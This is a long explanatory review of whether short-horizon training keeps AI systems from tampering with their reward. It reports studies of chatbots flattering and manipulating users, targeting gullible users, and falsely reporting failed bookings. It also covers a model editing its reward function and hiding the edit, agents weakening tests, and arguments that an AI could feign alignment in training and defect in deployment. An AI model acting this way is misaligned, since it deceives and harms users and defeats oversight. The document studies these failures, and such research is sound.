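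Ten of 30 Q-learning agents came to cooperate most of the time. This failure of myopia persisted when Krueger and colleagues ran the experiment for 50,000 steps instead of 3,000. However, they had given each agent one artificial memory of receiving −½ for defecting after a defection, and started it as if it had just cooperated. Without this set-up, the agent always learned to defect. So γ = 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour even without an outer loop, but the experiment provides little evidence about how often an ordinary myopic learner would fail.

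Context swapping, the proposed remedy, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that each spends only one step in a copy before another replaces it. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to a competitor. Swapping reduced failures to close to the level seen without an outer loop and prevented all the Q-learning failures. It worked less well with ten learners and an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

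### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also tested population-based training on a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and users of more loyal types arrive more often. The recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on something. That type of user then becomes more or less loyal depending on its interest in the top article. Its interest in that kind of article also grows, on the assumption that exposure makes people more receptive.

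The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks by ordinary supervised learning. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders, both with and without population-based training. In population-based training, an outer loop compared the recommenders' accuracy every ten steps and replaced the worst ones with copies of the best.

The outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made them change their users more. The mix of users and their interests shifted faster, and their interests shifted further overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated the audience. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders with the outer loop had changed their users more than equally accurate recommenders without it. Below 60%, the recommenders with the outer loop had changed their users less, which suggests that only fairly capable learners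 could exploit the opportunity to change users.

This is weaker evidence about real services than the unit tests are. Krueger and colleagues wrote the users' susceptibility into the simulation, which they describe as extremely crude, and the results held only when the initial mix of users was fairly even and the audience changed faster than individual interests. Context swapping also failed here. Once the copies of the news service had diverged, a recommender that was moved into another copy faced users with different tastes, so swapping mainly made learning harder for recommenders without an outer loop. With the outer loop, swapping had little effect on how much the users changed.

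### Models that learn from their own output

*Non-myopia stories* (2023), a forum post that collects explanations of how an AI system might become non-myopic, suggests that engineers act as something like an outer loop when they adjust their training set-ups and keep the best results. They compare far fewer candidates than population-based training does, so their selection may be too weak to matter. But they could compare the candidates over a long period. If a company released several chatbots for a month and built its next model from the one that kept the most users, it would be selecting for effects over a month, even if it had trained every chatbot on single replies.

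A model can also influence its successors through their training data. People post its outputs online or choose their favourites from several versions, and developers later train a new model on these outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when this cycle repeats. In its setup, a user sees K outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r measures how much people like that output. The next model then learns to reproduce the chosen outputs.

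If K is very large, each round multiplies the probability of an output by e^r and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. After t rounds, the probability of output x is therefore

p_t(x) ∝ p₀(x) · e^(t·r(x))

where p₀ is the original model. RLHF gives the same kind of formula. It usually maximises reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model, and the best solution is proportional to p₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β). The two are equal when β = 1/t. In other words, ten rounds of copying people's favourite outputs have the same effect as RLHF with a penalty strength of 0.1.

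This kind of selection can be fast. Suppose 1% of a model's replies flatter the user, and users like flattering replies one unit more than the rest. Each round multiplies the odds of flattery by about 2.7, so after five rounds about 60% of replies would be flattering. A small K slows this down, because no output can become more than K times as likely in one round. Mixing in real data at every round also limits how far the model moves from the original. But the mathematics assumes that each new model reproduces its training data perfectly and that people's tastes never change. Ferbach and colleagues tested it only on artificial data and small images.

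Each round of this cycle looks like consequence-blind training, but over several rounds people's reactions shape the model much as they do in RLHF. The model therefore gains by pleasing or misleading the user who chooses between its outputs. It doesn't yet gain by giving up present approval for later approval, because the user compares the outputs immediately.

That could change if an output affected how much similar text entered the next training set. Suppose a reply persuaded its readers to post more of the model's replies online. Even if readers liked it slightly less than other replies, it could add more text to the next model's training data, and its style would spread. The time between data collections would then work like the interval in population-based training.

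Whether a trait grows depends on how developers retrain the model. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave language models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity, and then trained a series of models on their predecessors' outputs. They used another language model to score each trait from 1 to 100, and counted a trait as amplified if it rose at least 15 points above its initial score in the fourth cycle or later.

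When each new model learned only to imitate its predecessor, most traits stayed the same or faded. In one set of experiments, the models wrote free-form documents for their successors, and only 12 of 270 trials amplified a trait. A small change in the original model's training could also determine whether a trait was amplified. In another experiment, superstitious optimism grew when the original model had learned it from 24 examples, but faded almost to zero by the sixth cycle when the model had learned it from 26.

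Preference training gave a different result. Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one reply over another, and always treated the newer model's reply as the better one. Traits reliably grew when they kept training the same model from cycle to cycle, in some runs to an extreme. When they instead restarted from the original model in each cycle, traits mostly didn't grow, and in the one configuration where a trait did, the growth stopped after the second cycle.

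Restarting from the original model therefore looks like a useful precaution against selection that builds up over many rounds. The experiment doesn't show that such selection would produce far-sighted behaviour, because none of the seven traits requires a model to do worse now to do better later. Still, something like the preference for newer replies could arise without anyone intending it. Users may get used to a model's habits, and developers may keep updating the same model on those users' preferences.

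### How a myopically trained system could acquire long-term goals

Even without an outer loop, a system might learn goals that extend beyond its training. *Non-myopia stories*, which uses "myopic" in the episodic sense, gives the example of a stamp-collecting AI that is rewarded at the end of each day for that day's stamps, so each episode lasts one day.

Training may favour simple goals. "Collect as many stamps as possible" is simpler than "collect as many stamps as possible before midnight", because it doesn't specify a deadline. The two goals often produce the same behaviour during training, and when they do, they earn the same reward. They lead to different behaviour when the AI could do better tomorrow by doing worse today. If it spent the day building a machine to print stamps, it would collect fewer that day, and training would weaken whatever led it to do so. A long-term goal can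 therefore survive myopic training most easily when pursuing it seldom reduces reward, or when the AI has a reason not to act on it yet.

An AI trained on short-horizon rewards could have a reason to act for the long run if it understands its own training. Suppose training rewards it for collecting stamps of any colour, but it wants only blue ones. If it thinks only about today, it passes up the other colours and receives less reward, so training changes it. If it also cares about getting blue stamps in the future, it may collect every colour during training so that its goal survives, then return to collecting only blue. The far-sighted version receives more reward, so short-horizon training could make a myopic system with the wrong goal more far-sighted. This argument comes from Hubinger, and it reverses the usual expectation that myopia protects against deceptive alignment.

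Training could also solve the problem by correcting the goal. *Non-myopia stories* suggests that this may be harder than making the system care about the future, because the intended goal may be complicated, while concern for the future could be a small change to a system that already understands its situation. Nobody knows which change would be easier in a real neural network. Training works by small adjustments, and a slight concern for the future helps only if it's already enough to make the AI behave better today. *Open Problems with Myopia* similarly suggests that training is unlikely to find a path to another dangerous goal, doing well in training for its own sake, on which every step improves performance.

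A system with long-term goals could also interfere with training by never trying a behaviour that it knew training would strengthen and that it didn't want to have. Training could then never reward that behaviour. The post calls this exploration hacking. If avoiding the behaviour loses the system reward, however, myopic training works against the avoidance.

Long-term goals can also come from imitating people. A language model trained on human writing can write as a chief executive who plans decades ahead, or as a fictional AI that wants to escape. Later training on short tasks may not remove that ability, and users sometimes find prompts that make a model abandon the behaviour this training taught it. The model needn't have a long-term goal of its own, as it may only be predicting what the character would do, without trying to make its next prediction easier. This matters for diagnosing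 the model's motives, but if the model is controlling a computer, carrying out the character's plan can have the same effects as pursuing its own.

People can introduce a concern for the future through the reward. If a rater scores a software feature by guessing how many users it will eventually attract, the model may learn to make the same forecast and choose features for their long-run effects. This is part of Richard Ngo's case against myopic training.

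One reader of *Non-myopia stories* ranked these causes by likelihood, putting the simplicity of long-term goals first, outer loops second and deception during training close to the bottom. The post's author thought the ranking reasonable, but both were giving their impressions, not measurements.

### Cooperation between successive copies

A system may act for the long run without caring about the future. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode but takes away 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about its current reward should press it.

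Suppose the agent reasons that its predecessor was almost identical and probably made the same choice. If both press the button, the agent gains 1 point from its own press and loses 10 from its predecessor's, leaving it with −9. If neither does, it gets 0. Refraining therefore looks 9 points better, even though the agent can't change what its predecessor did. By refraining, the agent protects its successor's reward while caring only about its own. Choosing as if similar agents' decisions will match one's own is called superrationality.

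Uncertainty can have the same effect. In another version, pressing the button gives the agent 1 point but takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know which step it is on should refrain if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000. Similarly, a system that can't tell whether it is still in training might behave well in case it is, and wait for a better opportunity, even though it cares only about the present decision.

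Myopic training discourages this kind of cooperation when cooperating reduces reward. An agent that refrains from pressing the button loses a point, so training makes refraining less likely. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* makes this argument about policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes REINFORCE. The commenter predicts that agents that want reward will learn not to cooperate with their copies if their training includes enough such situations. Population-based training is different because it selects whole policies, and a policy of cooperating does well when an agent's predecessors also follow it. The commenter is less confident about agents that are unsure where they are, because training may put little or no pressure on such beliefs.

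Once training ends, a deployed model could also begin to reason in this way without losing reward, and nothing would then correct it.

### An agent that ignores its influence on other agents

*Open Problems with Myopia* proposes looking for a "dumb decision theory", one designed to be unable to follow such reasoning. An agent that used it would never cooperate with its copies for the sake of an imagined deal, doubt which step it was at, or turn itself into an agent that did either. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) proposes a specific one.

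Lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) builds on causal decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the action whose effects it expects to be best. When an LCDT agent decides, it finds every path in its causal model from its decision to a decision by any other agent, including its own future self, and cuts the last arrow in each path. It then chooses as if its action could not affect those other decisions, although it can still predict them from what it already knows. The agent makes these cuts only when it decides, so it can keep learning how people really respond.

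The post tests this on a simplified case of deception. An agent passes through training stages, where an overseer is watching, and deployment stages, where nobody is, but it can't tell which kind it is in. Defecting during training earns 1 point and ends the game, while defecting in deployment earns 4. Cooperating earns nothing and takes the agent to the next stage. With one stage of each kind, always defecting earns 1 point, but defecting with probability 5/8 earns about 1.56 on average, because the agent sometimes reaches deployment and defects there. The agent therefore has a reason to hide its intentions for a while.

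An LCDT agent always defects. It believes that it can't influence the overseer, so it sees no benefit in cooperating during training, and defecting is better in deployment. This is intended because an agent that would misbehave after deployment also misbehaves in training, where developers can see the misbehavior and change the agent. Hubinger defended LCDT on these grounds and said that its purpose is to prevent deception, not to give the agent good goals.

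The restriction also removes a lot of useful behaviour. An LCDT agent won't ask someone to open a door, because it doesn't believe asking would make a difference. If a person assigns its reward, it is indifferent between all its actions, so it has no incentive to manipulate the person or to do good work. This is a severe limitation for RLHF, where the reward comes from a person or from a model of people's ratings.

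If an LCDT agent assumes that its future self will do nothing, it has no reason to begin a task that takes several steps. If it assumes that its future self will continue the work, it can make long-term plans, such as starting to build a factory that it expects to finish later. LCDT prevents only plans that work by changing other agents' decisions.

In the discussion below the post, one critic imagined an LCDT agent that burns a person's kite. The agent must not believe it has affected the person's choices, so it may still expect the person to fly a kite it knows no longer exists. Hubinger was willing to accept such inconsistencies because they appear only while the agent is deciding and don't interfere with its learning. The same critic pointed out that the agent could secretly swap the functions of two buttons before a person pressed one. It would think it had changed the result of the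 person's choice, but not the choice itself. A defender of LCDT replied that the agent would have no reason to hide the swap, but the critic noted that it would have no reason to reveal it either.

The agent also ignores harm that comes about through other agents' decisions. It might accept a terrible outcome of that kind for a tiny benefit elsewhere. It might even delete itself to free some disk space, since it assumes that its future self will act the same way regardless. Hubinger again answered that developers would see this in training and could correct it.

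All of these protections depend on the agent recognising which parts of its model are agents. If it represented a person as a collection of cells or molecules, it might not cut any arrows, and could manipulate the person as easily as it could operate a machine. An outsider might also exploit the agent by running a thousand simulated copies of it and rewarding whichever action they wanted. If the agent thought it was probably one of those copies, it could act for the outsider without believing that it had influenced anybody.

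Because of these lost abilities, *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* recommends using an LCDT agent mainly to simulate others. For example, it might predict the answer a person would give if they could consult many copies of themselves, each of whom could consult further copies. The agent would only have to match that answer and would not need to influence anyone. But an accurate simulation of people may contain parts that count as agents, and an LCDT agent would then misjudge the effects of adjusting its own simulation. Hubinger acknowledged this as a real concern.

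LCDT also describes how a finished system should make decisions, but not how to train a neural network to make them that way. A reader of *Open Problems with Myopia* thought that designing a system to ignore the right things might be about as hard as giving it good goals.

### Tracing long-run behaviour to its source

If a chatbot behaved well during training in order to preserve its values, that would show that short-horizon training doesn't guarantee myopic cognition. It wouldn't show that the short horizon caused the problem, or even that short-horizon training produced the long-term values, because developers rarely use only one kind of training. The model would have learned first from text by people who make plans and defend their principles. It might then have gone through RLHF, in which raters rewarded it for having firm values, and later through reinforcement learning on long tasks.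 Developers might also have trained it on text about how AI training works.

Researchers could separate these causes by testing the same model before and after each training stage, and by training otherwise identical copies with different horizons. If the long-run behaviour were present before reinforcement learning, imitation would be the more likely source. If it appeared only in models that developers had repeatedly updated and selected, an outer loop would be a better explanation. If it grew during training on single replies, with no such selection, that would be the most direct evidence against myopic training.

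## Have systems trained on single responses tampered?

Chatbots trained on single responses have learned to flatter and mislead the people who rate them, both in simulations and, in milder forms, in public use. There is much less evidence that they have interfered with the software that computes reward. In the best-known case, an artificial experiment, a language model that had learned to flatter and cheat occasionally edited its own reward function.

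### Which deployed systems have a short training horizon

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained the models behind ChatGPT. After training a model on examples of good responses, OpenAI gave it prompts, rated the responses it wrote and made the higher-rated ones more likely. The rating combined several signals, including whether a response was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it. If a response counts as one step, the training horizon is 1. OpenAI did not say how it weighted the signals or whether any of them covered a whole conversation.

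Meta disclosed more about an experiment on its own chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the weight of every reward and reports that Meta scored each reply separately, using up to ten earlier turns as context. The experiment also shows how a long-run aim can enter short-horizon training. Meta chose heart reactions as a reward partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later.

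Recommenders are harder to classify. One that ranks articles by the chance of the next click has a horizon of one step. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) list some recommenders as myopic, along with RLHF for language models. Other recommenders use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over many recommendations, and YouTube has explored longer horizons, partly to discourage clickbait. Carroll and colleagues warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system is myopic. This is true of chatbots too, because developers train many chat models on long tasks as well as single responses.

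### A chatbot trained to collect hearts

Han and colleagues tested reply-by-reply training on real users. Users of Meta's chatbot could leave a heart on a reply, and did so about 0.1% of the time. The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then used its predictions as a reward for a larger language model, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They trained one version of the chatbot with a weight of 0.1 on the heart reward and another with a weight of 0.3. Users randomly received one of these or a version trained without the heart reward, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

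Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger one. The first figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 19%. The chatbot became more cheerful, and the largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Its helpfulness score fell by 4% with the smaller weight and by 16% with the larger one.

Its replies also included goodbyes more often. Users tend to leave a heart as they end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were about twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the smaller weight and to 2.8% with the larger one. In some conversations, the most heavily trained version repeatedly output goodbyes to a user who had typed gibberish.

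This is single-step reward hacking, and it looks like gaming rather than tampering. During training, the reward came from a fixed model of past reactions, so the chatbot could not have earned more by changing real users' tastes. The goodbyes also fit a short horizon, because the chatbot can't earn more hearts after a conversation ends. A system that counted reward from later replies would have had some reason to keep the user talking. Han and colleagues suggest using retention as a future training signal, which could create that incentive.

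### Manipulation of simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model can influence its judge during training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst.

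| Setting | Steps | What earned good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Supporting a harmful wish, such as drug use | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreeing with the user | To endorse even extreme views |
| Booking assistance | 2 | Not admitting that the booking tool had failed | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
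| Advice on a risky action | 2 | The user taking the action and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |

The original model behaved acceptably in nearly every setting, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

All these behaviours influenced the judge rather than changing the software that recorded the feedback. The therapy and political replies mostly exploited what users already wanted, so they are closer to gaming than to tampering. The false booking report is a clearer case of tampering because it gave the user a false belief about the work being rated. One reply was enough because the user could not see the tool's error message.

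The advice setting comes closest to multi-step reward hacking. The model's first reply influenced what the user did, and the user's experience then affected later ratings in the conversation. Training only on the first rating would not have rewarded the model for that later effect. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic because it assumes that people who take a harmful action have a good experience and become more generous raters. It still shows that two steps can be enough for a model to gain reward by influencing its judge.

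### Singling out susceptible users

Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, only some of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. They described those who did as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent.

Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving the others appropriate advice. It could still do this when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. This didn't require a long horizon, because the clues were in the conversation and treating the two groups differently earned more immediate reward than treating everyone alike.

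Targeting made the harmful behaviour hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about bookings but began discouraging users from making them.

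Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. This reasoning usually justified encouraging a harmful wish as good for the user, and sometimes expressed a willingness to deceive the user for the same reason. They don't treat this as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

Paid raters may be harder to target than users because a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will score its reply, but it can still mislead them. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study with real people in which RLHF taught models to make wrong answers more convincing. Their own experiments used only simulated users, so the results show what such training can produce but not how often it would happen in public use.

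The comparison most relevant to myopia was inconclusive. When Williams and colleagues increased the horizon to as many as ten steps, harmful behaviour did not clearly increase. But training was unstable at those lengths, and they concluded that their method was too weak to optimise over them, so the result isn't evidence that longer horizons are harmless.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

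In its post-mortem, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs signal. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

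Each flattering reply could earn its own thumbs-up, so the behaviour did not require planning beyond a single reply. The flattery influenced the users who rated the replies but did not alter the reward system itself. OpenAI's account does not establish whether the model only exploited users' liking for agreement or also changed their beliefs and standards, so the episode is better evidence of gaming than of tampering.

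OpenAI initially blamed ChatGPT's flattery on having "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not having fully considered how people's use of the chatbot changes over time, according to a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. This suggests that longer-term feedback might have discouraged the flattery.

Reporting on how the company chose between versions makes that less certain. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* relays a New York Times investigation, which reported that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of ChatGPT's success. The Decoder adds that one candidate for the April update, labelled "HH", became the favourite in tests because users came back more often. If so, the candidate also did well on a measure that depended on what users did days later.

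This resembles the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues studied, with a company doing the selecting. OpenAI confirms part of the account. Its tests on small groups of users included usage patterns as well as ratings, and it released the update even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. This does not show that the model flattered people in order to bring them back.

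### Sycophancy in more recent models

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would include sycophancy tests in its launch decisions. The *GPT‑5 system card* later reported significant advances in reducing sycophancy.

The problem can still be measured, however. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on messages from invented users. They counted only cases where a model endorsed a claim it should have corrected or qualified. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of such cases by about 7 percentage points. This is a weaker form of the dependence on personal information that Williams and colleagues found, and it does not show that models have learned to single out vulnerable people.

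Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from RLHF. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that found sycophancy in models that had only been pretrained, and an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce that result on OpenAI's pretrained models. It also describes a comparison of 17 models in which training to follow human preferences increased sycophancy, while larger models and models trained for reasoning resisted it better.

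Human ratings show only a modest preference for agreement. In three collections of ratings examined by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and slightly negative in a collection designed to represent diverse values.

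Training can make a model much more sycophantic even when the average preference for sycophancy is weak. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that stronger optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. Suppose half of a model's replies are honest and score 1, and the other half are flattering and equally likely to score 0 or 2. Both kinds average 1. Under the RLHF formula given earlier, training multiplies each reply's probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. With β = 0.5, flattering replies rise from 50% to about 79% of the total, because training most favours the highest-scoring replies, which are all flattering.

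Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising these values had produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. They chose these values because they were likely to have this effect, so the result shows a possible cause but not how large its effect usually is.

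### From flattery to editing the reward function

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an experiment by Denison and colleagues on whether learning to flatter could lead a model to tamper with its own reward. They trained a language model in a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. In the first, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look complete.

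The final environment gave the model access to a version of its own code, including the function that computed its reward. The researchers had told the model that it was in training and given it a hidden scratchpad for planning. They never trained it in this environment, so any tampering had to carry over from what it had learned before.

The model edited its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of those, it also altered a file to hide what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful, without the earlier environments, never tried to tamper in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have tampered about 137 times, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference.

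Training the model not to flatter substantially reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it. Adding harmlessness training made no significant difference.

Unlike the chatbots that flattered users, this model tampered with its reward function. But the experiment isn't a clean test of short-horizon training, because altering a checklist or covering up an edit may take several actions, while echoing a user's politics takes one reply. Anthropic's summary doesn't give the length of the training episodes, so the results don't show that a model trained only on single responses would go on to edit its reward function.

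These results expose a gap in the argument from incentives, which concerns the behaviour that training strengthens. Training never strengthened tampering in the final environment. The model seems to have extended a general habit of cheating to a new opportunity. A short horizon would not necessarily prevent this if the model had already learned the habit from single-step cheating.

Anthropic did not claim that the models in public use in 2024 would behave this way, because those models had little awareness of their training unless someone explained it to them. The experiment is more than two years old, and more recent evidence of models interfering with tests and scoring code comes largely from systems trained on long tasks.

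### Recommenders that change their users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term "user tampering" for a recommender manipulating its users' opinions to increase long-term engagement. They distinguish it from tampering with the reward function, because a click counts for the same amount before and after the user changes. The recommender has altered how the user responds, which they classify as tampering with the environment's state transitions.

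The distinction affects which remedies might work. Several proposed protections for reward functions assume that the user's hidden preferences don't affect what the system observes next. A recommender violates this assumption because it learns about people from their clicks. A designer could instead reward it according to a model of the user's original tastes. But if the user later became interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the recommender, it would keep using the outdated model.

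Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the danger in a simulation. In each episode, a recommender made 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earned a point for every click. Recommending an article from the opposing side made left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on articles from their own side later. They trained the recommender with Q-learning to maximise its reward over the whole episode.

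The recommender learned a three-part strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the episode finding out what they liked, then mostly recommended right-wing articles during the second quarter. In the second half, it recommended left-wing articles, which these users were now more eager to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users and gave centrists what they already preferred. The strategy also carried over to types of user that were not in the training data.

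The strategy depends on a long horizon. The most left-wing user in training initially clicked on left-wing articles 40% of the time and right-wing ones 10% of the time, so each right-wing recommendation lost about 0.3 expected clicks, and seven would lose about 2.1. The simulation capped the chance of a click at 75%, so polarisation could add at most 0.35 clicks to each of the last 15 recommendations, or about 5.3 in total. A recommender that counted only the next click would have no reason to use the strategy, because the immediate loss would count but the later gain would not.

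The recommender could have scored well without polarising users. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a simple rule that chose sources at random for the first third of the episode and then kept recommending the one with the best results so far. The rule scored about as well, but repeated training runs still converged on the polarising strategy.

*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes another simulation, in which a recommender first built up users' engagement and then moved their beliefs towards the extremes. The simulation's designers had modified the reward to encourage this shift, so the result shows that such a strategy can work, but not that ordinary engagement rewards would produce it.

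Kasirzadeh and Evans based their simulated users on field studies in which seeing a lot of opposing political content on social media often made people more partisan. These studies make the strategy plausible, but they don't show that a deployed recommender has learned it. To test that, a company would have to separate the effects of its recommender from the other reasons people's interests change. It could train otherwise identical recommenders with short and long horizons, assign users to them at random, and see whether the long-horizon version gave up early clicks to change what people clicked on later.

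## How do the incentives change when long-horizon reinforcement learning is added?

Long-horizon reinforcement learning makes it worthwhile for an agent to give up reward early in a task for a larger reward later. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman give the example of a chess program that sacrifices its queen to win. Multi-step tampering also involves giving up early reward for a larger one later, so an agent trained this way can learn to tamper just as it can learn to sacrifice a queen.

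Developers use long-horizon training because myopic training requires more human work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that a person who trains a myopic agent must judge which early actions will prove useful, and that the agent has less room to find its own strategies. If the reward depends on the final result, training can find the useful early actions by trial and error.

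### The order of training

In the simplest sequence, a model learns first from existing text, then from examples of good responses, then from RLHF on single replies, and finally from outcome rewards on long tasks. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a technical report, describes a small language model trained in this order, with RLHF followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and then on tasks that require tools.

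Many recent models were trained differently. *GLM-5* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describe models that were trained on long software tasks before the stage that shaped their general replies. *Rufus-Air* (2026) also puts RLHF last, while *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) combines RLHF and task rewards in a single stage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says that developers of agents often skip preference training because a program can check whether the work is right.

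Other developers train several specialist models and then combine them by distillation, in which a single model learns to reproduce the specialists' outputs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes more than ten specialists, in areas such as mathematics and programming, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one for long tasks and one for alignment.

The order of training affects what protection single-reply training could offer. If it comes first, the good habits it teaches have to survive later training that rewards results on long tasks. If it comes last, it has to weaken habits learned on long tasks, even though its own prompts may not include such tasks. If separate specialist models are trained and then merged, the one that learned good habits in conversation may never have faced a long task before the merger.

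### How one reward reaches every step

In early RLHF, a training attempt was a single reply of about 500 tokens. An agent's attempt at a long task takes from 10 to more than 100 turns, and the environment responds between turns. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, cites a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The reward usually still comes only once, at the end.

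Working out which actions earned that reward is called credit assignment. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), largely avoids the question. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and the training algorithm gives attempt i the score

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then applies this score, called the advantage, to every token in the attempt. If it is positive, everything the agent did becomes more likely. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) uses the same principle to train an agent that operates apps through their screens, assigning each turn the advantage of the whole attempt.

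The method is crude because, as Zhang points out, one mistake at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. Similarly, if an agent weakens a test at turn 3 and then works honestly for 60 turns, a high final reward reinforces all of those actions. Over many attempts, though, the effects on honest actions tend to cancel out because they appear in both high-scoring and low-scoring attempts, while weakening the test appears mostly in high-scoring ones, so training gradually makes it more likely. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes the related problem that standard measures of success don't penalise an agent for taking unnecessary risks along the way.

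More precise credit assignment doesn't fix this. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports a move towards giving each step its own credit. In principle, researchers could measure a step's contribution by restoring the environment to the moment before it, trying another action and comparing the final rewards. If tampering raised the final reward, the tampering step would get credit for the increase. The model would then learn to tamper in less training, because less credit would go to irrelevant steps.

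### A two-step example

Suppose a coding agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Its first reward is a rater's score for the tests, and its second is the share of those tests that the program passes. The agent can write thorough tests, or it can tamper by writing tests so easy that almost any program would pass. The rater scores the easy tests slightly lower but doesn't notice the tampering.

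| First step | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Easy tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Thorough tests earn more reward than easy ones under step-by-step training (1.0 against 0.8) but less under whole-task training (1.5 against 1.8), even though the agent, the rater and the rewards for each step are the same. With a discount factor γ, tampering earns more whenever γ is above 0.4, so the training horizon doesn't have to be especially long to favour it.

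The speed of the change depends on how often the agent already tampers. Call that probability p. The expected total reward is 1.5 + 0.3p, and in a simple model, training adjusts the log-odds of tampering, ln(p/(1 − p)). The pull on the log-odds is the slope of the expected reward:

pull = p(1 − p) × 0.3

The factor p(1 − p) appears because training works by comparing attempts, which provides little signal when nearly all of them are alike. At p = 0.01 the pull is about 0.003, and at p = 0.2 it is about 0.048, or 16 times as strong. Under step-by-step training the 0.3 becomes −0.2, so the pull is towards honesty.

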